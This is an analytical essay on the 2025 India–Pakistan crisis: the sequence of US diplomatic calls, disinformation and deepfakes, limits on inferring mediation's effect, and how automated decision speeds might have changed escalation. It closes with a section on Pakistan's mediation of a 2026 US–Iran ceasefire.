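Fewer than 200 people died in the four days of fighting, many of them in shelling along the line that divides Kashmir. The ceasefire came within about a day of the American vice president's first reported call to India's prime minister.

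| Indian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 May, 9:30 p.m. | Vice President J.D. Vance calls Prime Minister Narendra Modi |
| 10 May, 3:00 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan (2:30 a.m. in McClafferty's chronology) |
| 8:00 a.m. | Reuters reports that Pakistan has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons |
| Before 8:30 a.m. | Secretary of State Marco Rubio speaks to Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir |
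| 9:15 a.m. | Pakistan's head of military operations calls his Indian counterpart, who doesn't answer |
| 11:00 a.m. | Pakistan's defence minister denies that any nuclear meeting is scheduled |
| Before 11:30 a.m. | Rubio speaks to India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar |
| 1:15 p.m. | The two heads of military operations speak |
| 3:30 p.m. | They agree to a ceasefire, effective from 5:00 p.m. |
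| 5:25 p.m. | President Trump announces the ceasefire |

The report of a nuclear meeting illustrates what Yusuf calls the multiple-audience problem. India could take it as a threat, Pakistani citizens as a sign of resolve, and Washington as a plea to intervene quickly. Clary thinks the report may have prompted Rubio's call to Munir, though the order of events is unclear.

### AI, drones and false reports

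The best-documented use of AI in the crisis was to deceive people. McClafferty describes realistic AI fabrications, known as deepfakes, in which Indian officials apologized to Pakistan and Pakistani leaders conceded defeat. People interviewed in both countries said the volume of contradictory reports made it hard to know which sources to trust.

Neither Clary nor McClafferty reports that AI selected targets or controlled weapons. The use of drones doesn't show that it did, because a drone may follow a pilot's commands or a programmed route. The Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones that India used come closest to autonomy because they can home in on radar signals, but a weapon can do that without machine learning. McClafferty also mentions swarm tactics, but many drones launched together can overwhelm air defences even without software to coordinate them.

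Much of the false information did not depend on AI either. Someone recirculated a video from 2015 as footage of an Indian strike on the Kirana Hills, where Pakistan was rumoured to store nuclear weapons. India denied any such strike, and Clary found almost no evidence of one. In the early hours of 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman claimed India had fired six missiles that all landed on Indian soil. Clary suggests Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for launching its own missiles, or may have misread signs of a coming Indian attack.

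No deepfake is known to have changed a government's decision. Pakistan's denial of its first drone attack had a more visible effect, because it made India's response look unprovoked to the Pakistani public. Governments can also check some rumours easily. Pakistan's leaders could ask their own officers whether anyone had bombed the Kirana Hills, but a mediator in Washington would have had to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and what the Pakistanis said.

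### Who ended the fighting

The United States was slow to get involved. On 25 April Trump said that India and Pakistan would "get it figured out one way or the other". Rubio urged restraint in calls to both governments on 30 April and 8 May, but Vance told an interviewer on 8 May that the war was "fundamentally none of our business". By 9 May American officials feared a dramatic escalation.

Accounts differ on why US officials changed their minds. The New York Times linked their alarm to the strike on Nur Khan, while CNN reported that alarming intelligence had already led Vance to call Modi. Clary finds CNN's chronology more consistent, since the call came more than five hours before the strike. If CNN's account is right, US officials foresaw the escalation but failed to prevent it.

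Trump announced that the United States had mediated the ceasefire, and later claimed to have used trade as an inducement. India denied this and said that the two militaries had reached the agreement directly, at Pakistan's request. Pakistan thanked Washington and, as Farwa Aamer of the Asia Society notes, nominated Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize. Each government had a reason for its account, since India has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir and Pakistan wants more of it.

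The table makes the Indian and American accounts easier to reconcile. The Americans apparently helped prepare an agreement that the two armies then made themselves. Two military officers settled the ceasefire over the hotline, but Rubio had spoken to Munir at least 45 minutes before Pakistan first tried to use it. Clary thinks Rubio got Pakistan to agree to seek a ceasefire in that conversation or in one soon afterward with its foreign minister. An Indian journalist close to Modi's government reported that Rubio then passed the offer to Jaishankar, who insisted that it come through the military hotline.

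They also seem to have acted like the mediator in the numerical example. Yusuf and Zeb write that Rubio succeeded after telling each government that the other would stop if it did. India had said publicly since its first strikes that it would escalate only in response to Pakistan, but Pakistan had little reason to believe it.

Clary concludes that the United States played a major role and that no other outsider was as effective. Iran's foreign minister and a Saudi minister had visited the Indian and Pakistani capitals, but what messages they carried is unknown. Clary also identifies an American inducement, Rubio's offer to help Pakistan start talks with India. Aamer describes the intervention as delayed but significant. BASIC's *Restraint at Risk* goes further than Clary and calls outside intervention necessary.

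The sceptical view is that both countries were ready to stop anyway. India had shown it could hit airbases across Pakistan, and Pakistan could tell its citizens it had struck back. Clary himself attributes Pakistan's decision to stop to both military pressure and outside persuasion. The sequence of calls is good evidence that American diplomacy hastened the ceasefire, but much weaker evidence that it prevented a major war.

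### What one ceasefire can prove

Mediation can accompany a ceasefire between nuclear powers even after they have bombed each other's airbases, but a single success doesn't show how often mediation works. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 percent probability that mediation matters. Suppose also that a mediated crisis has a 90 percent chance of ending quickly if mediation matters, and a 60 percent chance if it doesn't, because both sides are tired of fighting. After seeing one quick ending, the analyst should raise the probability that mediation matters only to 60 percent, which is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6).

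Studying more crises adds only limited evidence about whether outside mediation prevents war. Yusuf and Zeb count six militarized crises between India and Pakistan since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, none of which led to a major war. But if each crisis had carried a 20 percent risk of such a war, the chance of avoiding one all six times would still have been about 26 percent. The United States was also involved in most of these crises, so there are few unmediated ones to compare them with.

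American detachment can support opposite conclusions about India's willingness to use force. In *Has the U.S. Prevented Another India-Pakistan War?*, published on 5 May 2025, Yusuf (2025) argued that this detachment had weakened India's resolve to use force, because India could no longer count on Washington to restrain Pakistan. India attacked two days later. In 2026, Yusuf and Zeb suggested that India could have read the same detachment as a sign that Washington would stand back if India used force.

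Without an outside mediator, a government may hesitate to start a fight because nobody will stop it, or it may feel freer to start one because nobody will object. Analysts whose theory allows both effects need to specify in advance which one they expect. Otherwise, they can credit American influence whether or not India attacks.

### Which restraints held

BASIC's earlier research on India and Pakistan identified four mechanisms that reinforced their shared fear of nuclear war: third-party intervention, confidence-building measures, face-saving stories, and what the researchers called intimate enmity, a mix of hostility and familiarity that comes from shared history and culture. McClafferty found that all except intimate enmity operated in May 2025.

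Outside intervention restrained India and Pakistan only after they had exchanged several rounds of attacks. Confidence-building measures, agreements meant to reduce mistrust, had a mixed record. The two militaries used their hotline during the crisis, unlike in 2001–02, and India says it used it on 7 May to explain that its strikes were limited. But the officers who answer the hotline can't stop a war without their leaders' permission. On 10 May the Indian officer took four hours to speak to his Pakistani counterpart. The official reason was meetings, but Clary thinks the Indian government was probably deciding what to say.

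A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities also held. It did not protect Nur Khan, although Pakistan could have seen India's strike there as a sign that India could destroy its nuclear command. McClafferty considers this the most serious risk of inadvertent escalation in the crisis. The Indian officers interviewed insisted that the strike was not an attack on nuclear facilities.

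Both governments told their citizens that they had won. Claiming victory made it easier to stop fighting, but McClafferty found no evidence that the claims were decisive. They may also make the next crisis harder to end, because leaders who have boasted of success will find it harder to accept less. Modi has already said that India will answer any future terrorist attack on its own terms.

The agreement on nuclear facilities was the only one of these restraints that required no action during the fighting. The hotline and the American calls could work only because both governments paused long enough to use them.

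### If decisions had taken minutes

The conflict lasted about 87 hours. More than twelve hours passed between the strike on Nur Khan and the ceasefire agreement, and neither side launched another large wave of attacks while the officers were trying to speak.

If each country had instead let automated systems answer any attack within ten minutes, the four-hour delay on the hotline would have left time for 24 more strikes. Rubio would have been conveying an outdated offer, and Jaishankar's insistence on using the proper channel could have led to many deaths. Even at the actual pace, Vance's call came too late to prevent the strike on Nur Khan.

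Choosing targets carefully would also have been harder for software. India limited its attacks on 8 and 9 May to air defences, and its commanders described a coordinated process for controlling escalation. Software could follow a rule to hit only similar targets, but it would have trouble predicting whether Pakistanis would see a radar in Lahore as similar to a base near a small Indian city. It would also need to account for how Pakistan's public denial had changed the way people there would see the response.

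The agreement on nuclear facilities would probably have survived best. The two governments exchange lists of these sites every January, and programmers could enter them as places that no weapon may attack. But this would not protect an airbase near a nuclear headquarters unless someone had added it too.

Faster information could also have made the crisis harder to end. Clary believes Pakistan agreed to seek a ceasefire before it knew how little damage its missiles had done. Its leaders could therefore believe, or at least say, that they had restored deterrence. If software had compared satellite images and reported within minutes that almost every missile had failed, the leaders might have felt obliged to fire more. But reliable evidence that the other side was not preparing another attack would have made it safer to stop.

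Governments with faster military systems can still choose to wait. India waited fifteen days after the killings at Pahalgam before it attacked. In 2019 Pakistani leaders waited for daylight to find out what India had hit before they retaliated. But governments will be less willing to wait if they expect to lose those systems. India's attacks on radars gave Pakistan that worry, because each one left it less able to resist the next wave.

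### Diplomacy in the 2026 Iran war

Outsiders had weeks to mediate in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, but the most powerful state involved was now a combatant. No mediator could shift the balance of the war against the United States the way the United States could shift the balance against one side in a South Asian crisis.

SBS reports that American and Iranian officials held several rounds of talks mediated by Oman before the attack that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then struck Gulf states, many of which host American forces. Oman and Qatar, the usual mediators, also came under fire, according to PBS's *Mediators worked through threats and strikes to broker the U.S.-Iran deal*, and Pakistan became the main go-between.

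Pakistan had little power to coerce either side, but it had access to both. Alhurra credits Munir, the officer Rubio had called in May 2025, with starting the mediation in late March through his close ties to Trump and good relations with Iranian security officials. Pakistan also had its own interest in peace because the war was straining its fragile economy, which depends on imported oil and gas, according to ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

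Pakistan and China put forward a five-point plan for an immediate end to the fighting and the start of talks. Dawn's *How we got here* describes repeated calls to Turkey, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and other governments to win support for it. Meanwhile, the threats grew. Asia News Network's *Diplomacy pays off* (2026) records that Trump gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the world's oil, and that several ceasefire proposals failed.

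A two-week truce came on 7–8 April after about 40 days of fighting. DW's *How Pakistan brokered a US-Iran ceasefire, and what's next* (2026) reports that the United States, Israel and Iran agreed to it. But Israel took no part in the talks and, according to Alhurra, continued its own offensive. American and Iranian delegations met in Pakistan on 11 April, with Vance leading the American side. Georgetown University in Qatar's *How Pakistan brought Iran and the United States to the table* describes how these talks led to a 14-point ceasefire framework.

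The truce did not settle the war. Trump was planning further strikes but cancelled them when the mediators finally secured a deal. Days later the two governments signed an agreement meant to reopen the strait, lift an American blockade of Iranian oil and allow 60 days to negotiate over Iran's nuclear programme. In July, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reported that renewed fighting had already marred these pledges.

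Oman and Pakistan both helped the two governments negotiate, but only Pakistan obtained a ceasefire. Timing may explain the difference better than skill. By April both sides had been at war for weeks, and the closure of the strait gave Washington a strong reason to bargain.

There is no good evidence that AI-assisted targeting changed how much room the mediators had to negotiate. By the White House's count, American forces hit about 340 targets a day on average, so much could be destroyed during each day of talks. Faster targeting may have increased the damage, but Trump's ultimatums set the mediators' deadlines. He could also cancel the last planned strikes, no matter how quickly software had helped prepare them.
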